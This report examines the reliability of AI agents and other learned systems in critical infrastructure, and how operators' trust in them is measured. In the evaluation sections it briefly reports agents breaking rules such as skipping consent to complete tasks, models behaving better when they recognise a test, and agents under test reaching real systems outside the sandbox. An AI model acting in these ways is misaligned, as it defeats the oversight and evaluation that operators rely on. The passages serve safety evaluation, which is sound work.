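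Waymo had evidence of reliability before the outage. The confirmation requests had worked in smaller power cuts. *Waymo san francisco power outage*, a news report reposted by techyes, adds that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited the remote assistance programme against industry best practice a month earlier. Waymo's crash statistics were also good, but they rarely count a car that stands still in a junction, even if it blocks a fire engine. All of this evidence concerned single cars or ordinary demand. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car as independent.

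Waymo is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks in the situation the checks were meant for. The 7,000 crossings are weak evidence that the cars don't need these checks, because Waymo does not disclose how many of the crossings a human confirmed or how many cars got stuck.

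A fleet-wide monitor would have complemented the checks in each car. In the invented example, a rule to stop accepting passengers once 20 cars are waiting would take effect after two minutes. Waymo paused its service and brought the cars back in waves, but only as the power cut continued and the city was asking people to stay off the streets.

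## Do these methods work for language models and AI agents?

The collision avoidance networks, the grid assistant and the sepsis alarm each take a fixed list of measurements and return one of a few kinds of answer, whereas a large language model (LLM) takes almost any text and writes text in reply. Here, an AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a database or a simulator and reacting to the results. This definition excludes the trained grid controllers described earlier, which engineers also call agents.

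### Advice and control

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes, such as the running of a turbine or water pump. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies from seven countries. It places predictive models close to the equipment and language models mostly in business networks, where they may use data exported from the control network.

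Researchers want to bring language models closer to the equipment. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, survey such projects in power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputing and communication networks. Five of them show the range:

| System | What the language model does | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| GridMind | Turns an engineer's question into a study of grid operation or outages | Conventional solvers do the calculations |
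| DrAgent | Diagnoses grid faults from recordings | Operators can inspect each step |
| PowerChain | Assembles analyses of local grids from utility data | Examples that experts have verified |
| Grid-Agent | Plans fixes for voltage and overload problems | Validation, a sandbox and rollback |
| LUMI | Translates an operator's instructions into computer network settings | A structured language between the two |

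The first three give advice, while the last two come closer to control. Most of the power system projects are research systems, and their developers evaluated them on test grids, selected simulations or historical records.

Advice can also do harm, because a dispatcher under time pressure may follow it without checking it. In rare events, one language model for grid dispatch gave correct recommendations that could still be late or not urgent enough, a weakness that a score for correct answers would not measure.

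### Where the earlier assumptions fail

The ODD for the grid assistant could list ranges for load, wind power and the age of the readings, but it could not list every sentence a dispatcher might type or every document an agent might open while answering. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), many of the 15 models tested did worse when given five paraphrases of each task, although most coped well with failing tools and changed data formats. Across their four fields, Al-Refai and colleagues found no systematic description, comparable to an ODD, of where an agent's guarantees end.

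A developer can avoid part of this problem by restricting the actions instead of the text. An ODD for structured commands like LUMI's could specify which devices and settings an agent may control. But a command can be inside the ODD and still not be what the operator meant. If "line 12" becomes "line 21" in translation, the command will still pass every format and range check.

The supplier may also change the model, which resets the count of failure-free trials to zero. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the operator may not notice the change. A contract can fix the version, and the operator can run a standard set of requests every night to detect changes. With 200 requests, this test would almost certainly reveal a fall in the success rate from 95% to 85%. But if the rate of harmful answers rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, at least one would appear on only about 18% of nights.

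Formal verification is of little use for the model itself. Large language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the 2026 verification competition. Verification is also difficult because nobody can write a general rule for what counts as a correct reply.

Monitoring partly works for AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its own confidence after a task, and found that recent models' ratings matched their success rates much more closely than older models' ratings did. Monitoring also requires ratings that distinguish successes from failures, which a close match does not guarantee. Recent models had generally improved at making this distinction on customer service tasks but not on general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

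### Success once and success every time

Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's choice of words, so the same request can produce different answers. Rabanser and colleagues switched this randomness off wherever the supplier allowed it, but the results still varied. Likely causes are rounding and how busy servers group requests, which changes the order of the calculations.

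One success is therefore weak evidence of the next. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every run and the runs are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ = 0.43.

This figure depends on more than the average success rate. Suppose agent A always succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 10, while agent B has a 90% chance of succeeding on each task. Both average 90%. If an operator picks a task at random and runs it eight times, A has a 90% chance of succeeding every time, and B has a 43% chance. A is far easier to use safely, because the operator can find the ten tasks it fails and exclude them.

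Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference as outcome consistency. With p̂ as the share of successful runs on a task, they average

(2p̂ − 1)²

over all tasks. Agent A scores 1. Agent B scores 0.64 if the number of runs is very large. They ran each task only five times, which flatters an inconsistent agent. On five runs, even an agent whose results were coin flips would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

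The 15 models tested came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose substantially over that time, but overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence ratings, improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks for a general assistant. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

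Errors also accumulate within a run. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake in only 61% of runs. Agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so this figure is too low for a database search, but correction may come too late once an action has reached physical equipment. Al-Refai and colleagues cite tests of language models that fly drones. Under normal conditions, the leading models scored at least 0.95 for both mission completion and safety, but their performance fell by 30% to 40% on a bad network connection.

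### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert typically needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time a human expert needs. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

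For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's first figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the tasks by a factor of more than five. Critical systems need far higher rates than 80%. If the fitted curve continued to hold, the horizon for any success rate p would be

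h(p) = h₅₀ × (h₈₀ / h₅₀)^k, with k = ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln 4.

Newer agents have much longer horizons. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The last column of the table applies GPT-5's curve to a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

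| Chance of success | GPT-5 | Invented 16-hour agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 16 h |
| 80% | 25 min | 2 h 55 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 1 h 5 min |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 3 min 25 s |
| 99.99% | 0.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

The rows below 80% are extrapolations, and the last one is absurd if taken literally, but they show that a horizon of many hours is not evidence of a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The curve may also be wrong at its ends. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. A commenter in *Claude Opus 4.5 Achieves 50%-Time Horizon Of Around 4 hrs 49 mins* points out that the model completed a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours, and a curve that only falls with task length cannot fit both results.

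The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all of them came from software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task. These horizons therefore don't show how long an agent could run a water treatment plant.

### Why a test result may not carry over

Some test items are flawed. Rabanser and colleagues report that an earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When they dropped these tasks, accuracy rose for all agents. The confidence ratings also looked better, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that solved the task look overconfident. METR also had to remove flawed tasks, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on its 2026 update.

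Cleaning up a test also leaves fewer tasks in it. If an agent succeeded once on each of the remaining 26, the formula for failure-free trials would show only that its failure rate is probably below 11%. Running each task five times would show more about how consistent the agent is, but it would not add new kinds of task.

A score can also reward the wrong behaviour. Al-Refai and colleagues report that leading agents completed 24.3% of tasks on ST-WebAgentBench, a test of office work on websites, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, such as the requirement to ask for consent. More than a third of the apparent successes broke at least one rule. A developer who selects or trains agents by completion rate alone will favour those that skip asking for consent, although these results do not prove that the agents were aiming at the score. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their own reliability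 measures could also be gamed.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. A small network in a good simulator receives the same kinds of numbers as in real use, but a language model can detect a test from file names, dates or an unusually tidy request. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 1 of 500 real requests, recognises 95% of test requests as tests, and never does harm in those. The measured rate of harm would be 0.05 × 0.002, or 1 in 10,000. More trials of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. Building tests from real requests and comparing the results with logs from actual use would help.

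In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents being tested had reached real systems outside the test environment, so developers also have to test the barriers meant to keep agents inside it.

### Narrow permissions and checks on outputs

The most promising response is to make the system's safety depend less on the model. An agent that can only read a copy of the plant's data cannot open a valve, whatever text it produces. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI, so the AI doesn't need lasting access to that network. Al-Refai and colleagues favour designs that treat the model as untrusted and use separate software to authorise its actions. They acknowledge that this makes a system more complex and may limit what the agent can do.

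The second safeguard is a deterministic check, done by ordinary software that always gives the same result for the same input. In GridMind, the language model selects the study and a conventional solver calculates the flows. The load-flow check described earlier for the grid assistant would also suit an agent that proposes switching actions.

Such a check can reduce the amount of testing the agent needs. Suppose the operator accepts one harmful action in 10,000 requests, and the check misses one harmful proposal in 100. The agent may then make one harmful proposal in 100 requests. Showing that it meets this limit takes 299 failure-free trials, compared with about 30,000 for a limit of one in 10,000. Engineers have to measure the check's miss rate separately, using the kinds of harmful proposals the agent actually makes. The calculation also assumes that the agent and the check fail independently.

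Rollback, which restores the earlier state after a bad action, is a weaker safeguard outside a simulator. For example, closing a breaker again does not undo a blackout. Al-Refai and colleagues also caution that the evidence for most of these safeguards comes from trials rather than proof. An agent's plan can pass a final check even if the agent made an unsafe tool call earlier.

### A scorecard for agents

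Al-Refai and colleagues propose that every evaluation of an agent include a trustworthiness scorecard next to the task success rate. The second column shows their six measures applied to an agent that helps run a power grid.

| Measure | Question for a grid agent |
|---|---|
| Unsafe-action rate | How often does it propose or attempt something that endangers the grid? |
| Severity of constraint violations | Is the overload 1% for a minute or 40% for an hour? |
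| Robustness to rare events | Does it still work during a storm with three lines out? |
| Usefulness of explanations | Do dispatchers decide better with them than without? |
| Completeness of the audit trail | Can an investigator trace an action back to the request, the data and the approval? |
| Human override behaviour | How often do dispatchers overrule it, and what happens then? |

The proposal is for developers to measure these over long periods of operation, with failing tools and corrupted readings. It sets no pass marks. Measuring rare events and explanations requires expensive trials, and those for explanations need real operators working under time pressure.

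It is useful to report how often violations occur separately from how severe they are. Rabanser and colleagues combine the two in a safety score. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one has a severity of 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with severe violations in 1% of tasks therefore both score 0.99, though a grid operator would much prefer the first. Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their reliability average so that good results on other measures cannot hide a poor one on safety. Another language model judges the violations, so its errors affect the score.

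### What the agencies advise

CISA and its partners write in their guidance that language models and similar AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself, they explain, and it can produce plausible but false information. "Safety" here means protecting people and property from physical harm, not data security.

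The guidance is voluntary, and it does not advise operators to keep language models out of infrastructure altogether. It names better decision-making, lower costs and optimised maintenance schedules among the possible benefits. For AI in general, it advises operators to:

- limit active control of equipment without a human in the loop;
- set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual operation;
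- test first on separate equipment, then on realistic systems that are not in production;
- require suppliers to disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice, and to let the operator switch AI features off.

The guidance is weakest where it is unclear whether a decision counts as a safety decision. If a language model recommends postponing the inspection of a protective relay, the operator may treat this as a maintenance decision, although a relay that fails to trip can injure someone. An operator who follows the guidance should therefore classify each use by what a wrong answer could lead to, regardless of which department it comes from.

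### The case for wider use

A strict reliability target for every use would rule out many applications where mistakes do little harm. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required reliability should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable if it worked autonomously. Programmers already use AI assistants widely despite such failures, because they can review the code before it takes effect.

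Suppose an engineer needs two hours to analyse a grid fault, but only ten minutes to check an agent's draft. If one draft in ten is wrong and the engineer then starts again, the average time is 10 + 0.1 × 120 = 22 minutes. Even if the engineer misses one in five of the wrong drafts, only 2% of the reports contain an error, which may be no worse than when tired engineers work unaided. This approach requires that checking is much quicker than doing the work and that errors can be reversed. Both conditions hold for many reports, searches and maintenance plans, but seldom for a switching decision that must be made within a few minutes.

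Recent progress also supports wider use. The newest models in Rabanser and colleagues' tests broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which a deterministic check could often catch.

Some tasks may also happen too fast for a human to approve them. Sheh and Stanley's examples for NIST's planned profile include agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously, provided developers have tested and verified their guardrails. This is compatible with CISA's position if the agent only isolates an office laptop, but not if it can also disconnect the computer a dispatcher uses to run the grid, because that is a safety decision.

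## How is an operator's trust measured?

Many safeguards for a critical system depend on a person, such as a dispatcher who rejects a bad switching action or a nurse who acts on an alarm. These safeguards fail if the person trusts the system too much or too little. Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers infer it from what people report, what they do and how their bodies react. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, warn that researchers often say they have measured "trust" when they have measured only one part of the trust process, such as a person's judgement of the system's ability.

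### The most common questionnaire

Researchers most often measure an operator's trust with the Trust in Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in a journal in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how the scale was built. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped the researchers reduce a long list of words to 96, and 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. Then 30 people compared 30 of the words in pairs, and the researchers wrote the scale's 12 statements from the groups of similar words. Only ten of those 30 people had machines in mind, while the others thought of trust between people or trust in general.

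Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five express distrust, for example "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is reliable" and "I am familiar with the system". To get a single score, researchers reverse the five distrust ratings by subtracting them from 8, then average all 12. A dispatcher who rates every distrust item 2 and every other item 5 scores

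(5 × 6 + 7 × 5) / 12 = 5.4.

Jian and colleagues presented the scale as a proposal that still needed validation. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review on a site about human-robot interaction, finds that the original paper meets only 6 of 13 guidelines for developing a scale. The paper does not define trust or report a test of reliability or validity. Its participants rated single words, so it is unclear whether anyone tried out the scale's finished statements.

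Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* that the original form also skews answers towards positive ratings, so scores tend to be too high. They also found that at least 100 reports had used the form unaltered. The order of the items is a plausible cause of the bias, because all five negative statements come first. Someone who has just declined to call a system deceptive or underhanded may then rate it generously.

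If the bias is similar for every system, it matters little when researchers compare two assistants on the same form, but it matters more for a rule with a fixed cutoff, such as retraining every dispatcher who scores above 5.5. Shuffling the items might reduce the bias, but *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) cautions that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undermine the survey.

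### Does the scale work for AI?

McGrath, Lack and colleagues tested the scale in four online studies with participants in the United States (*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, 2025). Each participant read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. In half of the descriptions, the system performed well or treated its user fairly, and in the other half it did not.

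| Study | Participants | What varied | Cronbach's alpha, 12 items | Cronbach's alpha, 3 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | Performance | 0.94 | – |
| 2 | 270 | Integrity | 0.94 | – |
| 3 | 182 | Performance | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 180 | Integrity | 0.95 | 0.97 |

People reported more trust in the better systems. In the first two studies, the average scores differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system, even after McGrath and colleagues accounted for age, education and a general tendency to trust machines.

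The short form has three items, on which users rate how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. Researchers need a short form because the full scale's 12 questions interrupt the work, so most studies ask them only at the end of a task. The three items worked about as well as the full scale in both tests, although none mentions integrity.

Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to different items agree. For k items with an average correlation of r, its standardised form is

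α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

An alpha of 0.97 from only three items implies an average correlation of about 0.92, so the items are almost the same question. The short form is therefore consistent, but that does not prove it measures trust. A stronger test would check whether scores predict what people do with a real system. McGrath and colleagues recommend that test but did not run it, and their participants were not operators of critical systems.

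### One scale or two?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites. The more strongly people associated a word with trust, the less they associated it with distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. This shows that "trust" and "distrust" have opposite meanings, but a person could still feel both towards the same system. For example, a dispatcher might trust the grid assistant in normal operation and be wary of it when a line is out.

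Scharowski and Perrig (2024) had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and concluded that trust and distrust are distinct and can coexist. McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of questionnaire items, but say the split may come from the negative wording of the first five items.

A single average over trust and distrust items can hide differences between operators. An operator who answers 6 to everything scores 4.3, close to the 4.0 of one who answers 4 to everything. The first may have strong reasons both for and against relying on the system, or may not be reading the questions. Reporting separate averages for the trust and distrust items requires no extra data and at least shows that the first operator's answers are unusual.

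### Scales for air traffic controllers

General wording in a trust questionnaire can confuse specialists. An air traffic controller who reads "The system provides security" might think of keeping aircraft apart or of protection against hackers. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003) therefore presents SATI, an index that EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, developed to measure controllers' trust in computer tools. *Adapting a Human–Automation Trust Scale to an Air Traffic Management Environment* (2014) reported that the field still had no validated standard, and modified the scale by Jian and colleagues in two phases to suit controllers.

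A specialised scale is easier for its users to understand, but its scores are harder to compare with those from other fields. An operator who wants to follow trust in one control room over several years should probably accept that disadvantage.

### Acceptance, checking and overriding

Behavioural measures record reliance instead of attitudes. The acceptance rate is the share of outputs that the operator adopts, the override rate is the share they reject or replace, and the checking rate is the share they verify before deciding.

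Suppose a dispatcher receives 200 suggestions, accepts 170 and overrides 30. She checks 50 of the 200 by running a load-flow simulation before deciding, and accepts 30 of those. Her acceptance rate is 85%, her override rate 15% and her checking rate 25%. She accepts 140 suggestions, or 70% of the total, without checking them, a figure that can be calculated from the log but not from the acceptance rate alone.

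The software can log these rates without interrupting anyone. The log should also cover the time when an alarm is silent. A nurse who stops checking on patients because the sepsis alarm has not sounded is relying on it heavily, even though there is no output for her to accept.

### How a high acceptance rate can hide overtrust

None of these rates shows whether the operator was right to rely on the system. To determine this, evaluators need the operator's first judgement, the AI's advice, the operator's final decision and the correct answer. The informative cases are those in which the operator and the AI disagree at first.

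Take 100 such cases in which one of the two is right:

| | Operator adopts the AI's advice | Operator keeps own judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Operator is right | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Three rates follow from the table:

- Acceptance: 84 / 100 = 84%
- Correct reliance on the AI: 54 / 60 = 90%
- Correct self-reliance: 10 / 40 = 25%

The operator gave up a correct judgement in 30 of 40 cases, which is overtrust. The 84% acceptance rate doesn't show this. At that rate, the final decision could be right in anywhere from 44 to 76 cases, depending on which advice the operator adopts. Here it is right in 64, only four more than if the operator had always followed the AI.

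The 25% is also uncertain because it rests on only 40 cases. If these are independent, the true rate could lie between 13% and 41%. Collecting more cases takes time. If a dispatcher and the assistant disagree on one request in 20, it takes 2,000 requests to get 100 disagreements.

Cases in which the operator is right and the AI is wrong become rarer as the AI improves. Testers can plant wrong advice in a simulator to create enough of these cases, but if they plant too much, operators come to think the assistant is worse than it is. Asking operators for a first judgement before they see the advice may also change the result, because it makes them think the problem through. In a real control room, a dispatcher in a hurry may not form a first judgement.

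### Signals from the body

Physiological measures could track an operator's trust continuously without asking the operator questions. An eye tracker measures where an operator looks and for how long. Electrodes on the skin detect changes in sweating, which accompany arousal, and electrodes on the scalp record electrical activity in the brain.

None of these signals is specific to trust. Skin conductance can rise because the dispatcher doubts the assistant, because a storm is approaching or because a supervisor has walked in. Researchers therefore train a classifier to connect the signals with trust, using examples of trusting and distrusting moments. Those examples have to come from questionnaires or behaviour, so any errors in those measures carry over to the classifier.

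Accuracy figures for such classifiers can mislead. Suppose 40 people make 100 decisions each, and a classifier correctly identifies whether they trust the system in 75% of those decisions. If people reported trust in 70% of the decisions, a program that always answered "trust" would be right 70% of the time. The 4,000 decisions are also much weaker evidence than 4,000 independent ones would be, because each person's responses resemble one another. The classifier therefore needs to be tested on people whose data was not used to train it.

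Even a real accuracy of 75% would be of limited use in a control room. If a dispatcher overtrusts the assistant 5% of the time, and the classifier catches 75% of those moments but wrongly flags 25% of the others, only about one in seven of its warnings is correct.

Eye tracking is more useful when it supports a behavioural measure. If the log shows that a dispatcher opened the load-flow simulation, an eye tracker can show whether she looked at the result before accepting the suggestion. This doesn't require a theory of how trust affects the eyes, but it can't establish whether she understood the result.

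### Comparing trust with performance

A trust score alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated. A score of 5.4 out of 7 could mean overtrust in a bad assistant or undertrust in an excellent one. Trust scores and success rates also have different units, so one cannot be subtracted from the other.

A more direct method is to ask operators how often they expect the system to be right and compare their estimates with its measured success rate. A model's calibration error is measured in a similar way, but with the model's stated confidence in place of the operator's estimate. The comparison has to be made separately for each kind of situation, as this invented example for the grid assistant shows.

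| Situation | Share of requests | Dispatcher's estimate | Measured success | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 70% | 90% | 98% | −8.0 |
| One line out | 30% | 88% | 70% | +18.0 |
| Overall | 100% | 89.4% | 89.6% | −0.2 |

The dispatcher undertrusts the assistant in normal operation and overtrusts it during outages, when a mistake is most dangerous. On average, however, her trust seems almost perfectly calibrated. A questionnaire at the end of the shift would mix the two situations in the same way.

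An acceptance rate equal to the AI's success rate is a poor target. In the 100 disagreements above, the AI is right 60% of the time. An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad would be right in 60 cases by always accepting the AI's advice, but in only 52 on average by accepting a random 60% of it. A calibrated operator does better than either strategy by recognising the situations in which the AI tends to be wrong.

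Frequent checking is not proof of undertrust, because how much an operator should check also depends on the harm an error could do. If a check takes a minute and a wrong switching action could black out a city, the dispatcher should check the suggestion even if she rightly trusts the assistant.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, who developed a 16-item scale for laypeople using medical AI, stress in *Human and AI Trust* (2025) that people who trust a system do not always act on that trust. They recommend measuring the attitude and the behaviour separately.

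Operators' actions do not always reflect their trust, partly because they do not always have a choice. A dispatcher with three alarms and two minutes may accept a suggestion she distrusts because she has no time to find a better one. A nurse may respond to every sepsis alert because hospital rules require it. A dispatcher who trusts the assistant may also override a good suggestion because she knows about maintenance work that is missing from its data.

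A questionnaire usually asks about the system in general, while each decision an operator makes concerns one case. Kohn and colleagues add that trust changes during an interaction, so an occasional questionnaire can miss a fall in trust that shows in the operator's decisions. People who only read about a system, as in McGrath and colleagues' studies, have nothing at stake, so their stated intentions may not reliably predict what they would do at work.

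Disagreement between the measures can be useful. If dispatchers report little trust but accept nearly everything unchecked, they probably lack the time or the means to check, which is a serious hazard. An assessor could wrongly conclude from the questionnaire alone that the dispatchers are careful, or from the log alone that they are satisfied.

### NIST's draft model of user trust

In 2021, NIST proposed calculating a user's trust from its likely ingredients instead of asking about it or observing it. The model by Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, starts with the user's general readiness to trust AI and multiplies it by how trustworthy this particular system seems in this context:

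trust = user trust potential × user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness.

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. User experience mainly means how usable the system is. Perceived technical trustworthiness is a weighted sum over nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. For each characteristic c, the user's rating of its importance, q, is divided by the sum of all nine ratings to give the weight p. The measured value m, divided by the risk r on a scale from 1 to 10, shows how sufficient that value seems:

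perceived technical trustworthiness = Σ p_c × (m_c / r).

Stanton and Jensen illustrate this with a doctor who uses a diagnostic system in critical care and a student who uses a music recommender. The table corrects a small arithmetic error in the doctor's weight, and the last row applies their formula to all nine characteristics.

| | Doctor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of accuracy | 9 / 65 = 0.138 | 9 / 44 = 0.205 |
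| Measured accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Risk | 10 | 2 |
| Contribution of accuracy | 0.012 | 0.092 |
| Perceived technical trustworthiness | 0.074 | 0.288 |

The same accuracy contributes about seven times as much for the student, because a wrong song does little harm. It is sensible to assume that people demand more of a system when more is at stake, but the formula overstates the effect. At a risk of 10, even a system with 100% on all nine characteristics would score only 0.1. Stanton and Jensen treat the score as a probability in their illustration, which would mean that a doctor has at most a 10% chance of trusting a flawless diagnostic system.

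The formula also uses measured accuracy rather than the user's belief about it. It therefore leaves out a typical case of overtrust, such as a nurse who thinks an alarm is right 99% of the time when it is right 90% of the time. Like the weld protocol's total, the sum can also hide a fatal weakness. The doctor gives accountability the highest importance, but the system's 0% score on it only lowers the total.

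Stanton and Jensen call the multiplication illustrative and do not specify how to rate risk or which scale to use for sufficiency. They collected no data from users. When NIST (2021) announced the draft that May, Stanton said that the model drew on others' research and asked what work could validate it experimentally. The comment period ended on 30 July 2021. NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023, in a notice that gives no reason and lists no replacement, and now provides it only for historical purposes.

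## Can changes in operators' trust reveal failures early?

A trust measurement describes the operator, but a change in it may also be evidence about the system. A dispatcher who uses the grid assistant every day may notice odd suggestions weeks before they lower its monthly success rate. She then checks and overrides more suggestions, and both changes appear in the log.

A rise in operators' overrides is evidence of a fault only if it is more likely when there is a fault than when there is none. To give early warning, it must also come before the people responsible for the system recognise the fault in some other way.

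### Four combinations of trust and performance

| | Good performance | Bad performance |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | No sign of a fault | Fault in the system, and in the training or interface that should have helped operators notice it |
| **Low trust** | Fault in the interface or in training | Fault in the system, which operators have noticed |

*Why AI Trust Breaks Down in Operational Environments*, an opinion piece about building management, gives an example of an interface fault. An AI assistant recommends urgent action on a ventilation unit, but the alarm, the maintenance records and the building model call the unit by different names. The recommendation may be right, but nobody can quickly confirm that all three refer to the same unit. If nurses ignore an improved sepsis alarm because nobody told them it had changed, the problem is more likely to be training.

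The table refers to true performance, but an organisation sees only measured performance, which can lag behind. If trust falls while the measured success rate stays good, the cause may be the interface, the training or a system fault that has not yet affected the statistics. Falling trust can give early warning only if the organisation can tell these causes apart, which it can't do from the override rate alone.

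### A control chart for overrides

A control chart plots a count over time and marks the limits that chance rarely exceeds. Suppose dispatchers normally override 4% of the grid assistant's recommendations, and the operator counts the overrides in every batch of 200. With n recommendations and a normal override rate of p, the expected count and its standard deviation are

np = 200 × 0.04 = 8

√(np(1 − p)) = √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 2.77.

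A batch with 16 overrides is therefore (16 − 8) / 2.77 = 2.9 standard deviations above normal. The usual alarm limit is three standard deviations, or 16.3 overrides, so it takes 17 overrides to raise an alarm. Chance alone produces 16 or more in about one batch in 140. If 20 control rooms each complete a batch a week and investigate every count of 16 or more, they will have about seven false alarms a year in total.

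The chart can also be slow to reveal a fault. If a fault doubles the true override rate to 8%, a batch reaches 16 overrides only slightly more than half the time.

These figures hold only if each override is independent of the others. If overrides always came in pairs, because a dispatcher who rejects a suggestion also rejects the next one, 16 overrides would be only 2.0 standard deviations above normal. The chart also cannot signal a fall in overrides, because its lower limit is below zero. Even a batch with no overrides raises no alarm, although this would happen by chance only about once in 3,500 batches. Such a batch could mean that the assistant has improved or that the dispatchers have stopped checking its suggestions.

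Control charts have had some success with clinical alerts. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) tested them retrospectively on 154 alert rules. The charts had a sensitivity of 95%, but only 29% of their alarms were correct.

### What an investigator would check next

The investigator would start by sorting the 16 overrides by dispatcher, date and situation. If one new dispatcher made most of them, training is the likely cause. If the overrides began on the day of a software update, or all concern one substation, a system fault is more likely. The investigator would then replay the rejected suggestions in a load-flow simulation, using both independently checked readings and those the assistant received. If the suggestions were sound, the investigator would ask the dispatchers why they rejected them and look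 for changes in staff, working rules or the display.

A case at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, shows why the interviews matter. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigation of an alert about patients who lacked the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it.

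The interviews pointed to other causes. The clinic had ended universal masking at about that time. The alert also went to bedside nurses, many of them new, who felt that infection surveillance was not their job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it only to infection control administrators. The rise in overrides had revealed a real problem with the alert's design and its users' roles, not with its logic.

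### Disengagement reports of self-driving cars

California collected one of the best-known public records of people overriding a learned system. From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars there had to report disengagements every year. The former rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined these as deactivations of the autonomous mode when a failure was detected or safe operation required it. The count therefore combined failures detected by the technology with drivers' own judgements, and only the drivers' judgements reflect trust.

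The reports were also slow to appear. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), announced the reports for December 2024 to November 2025 on 20 February 2026, so a takeover on the first day of that period became public almost 15 months later. The DMV also says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

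The DMV has since dropped the requirement in regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now have to report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. The DMV's February proposal also listed hard braking, immobilised cars and police notices of traffic violations among the new measures.

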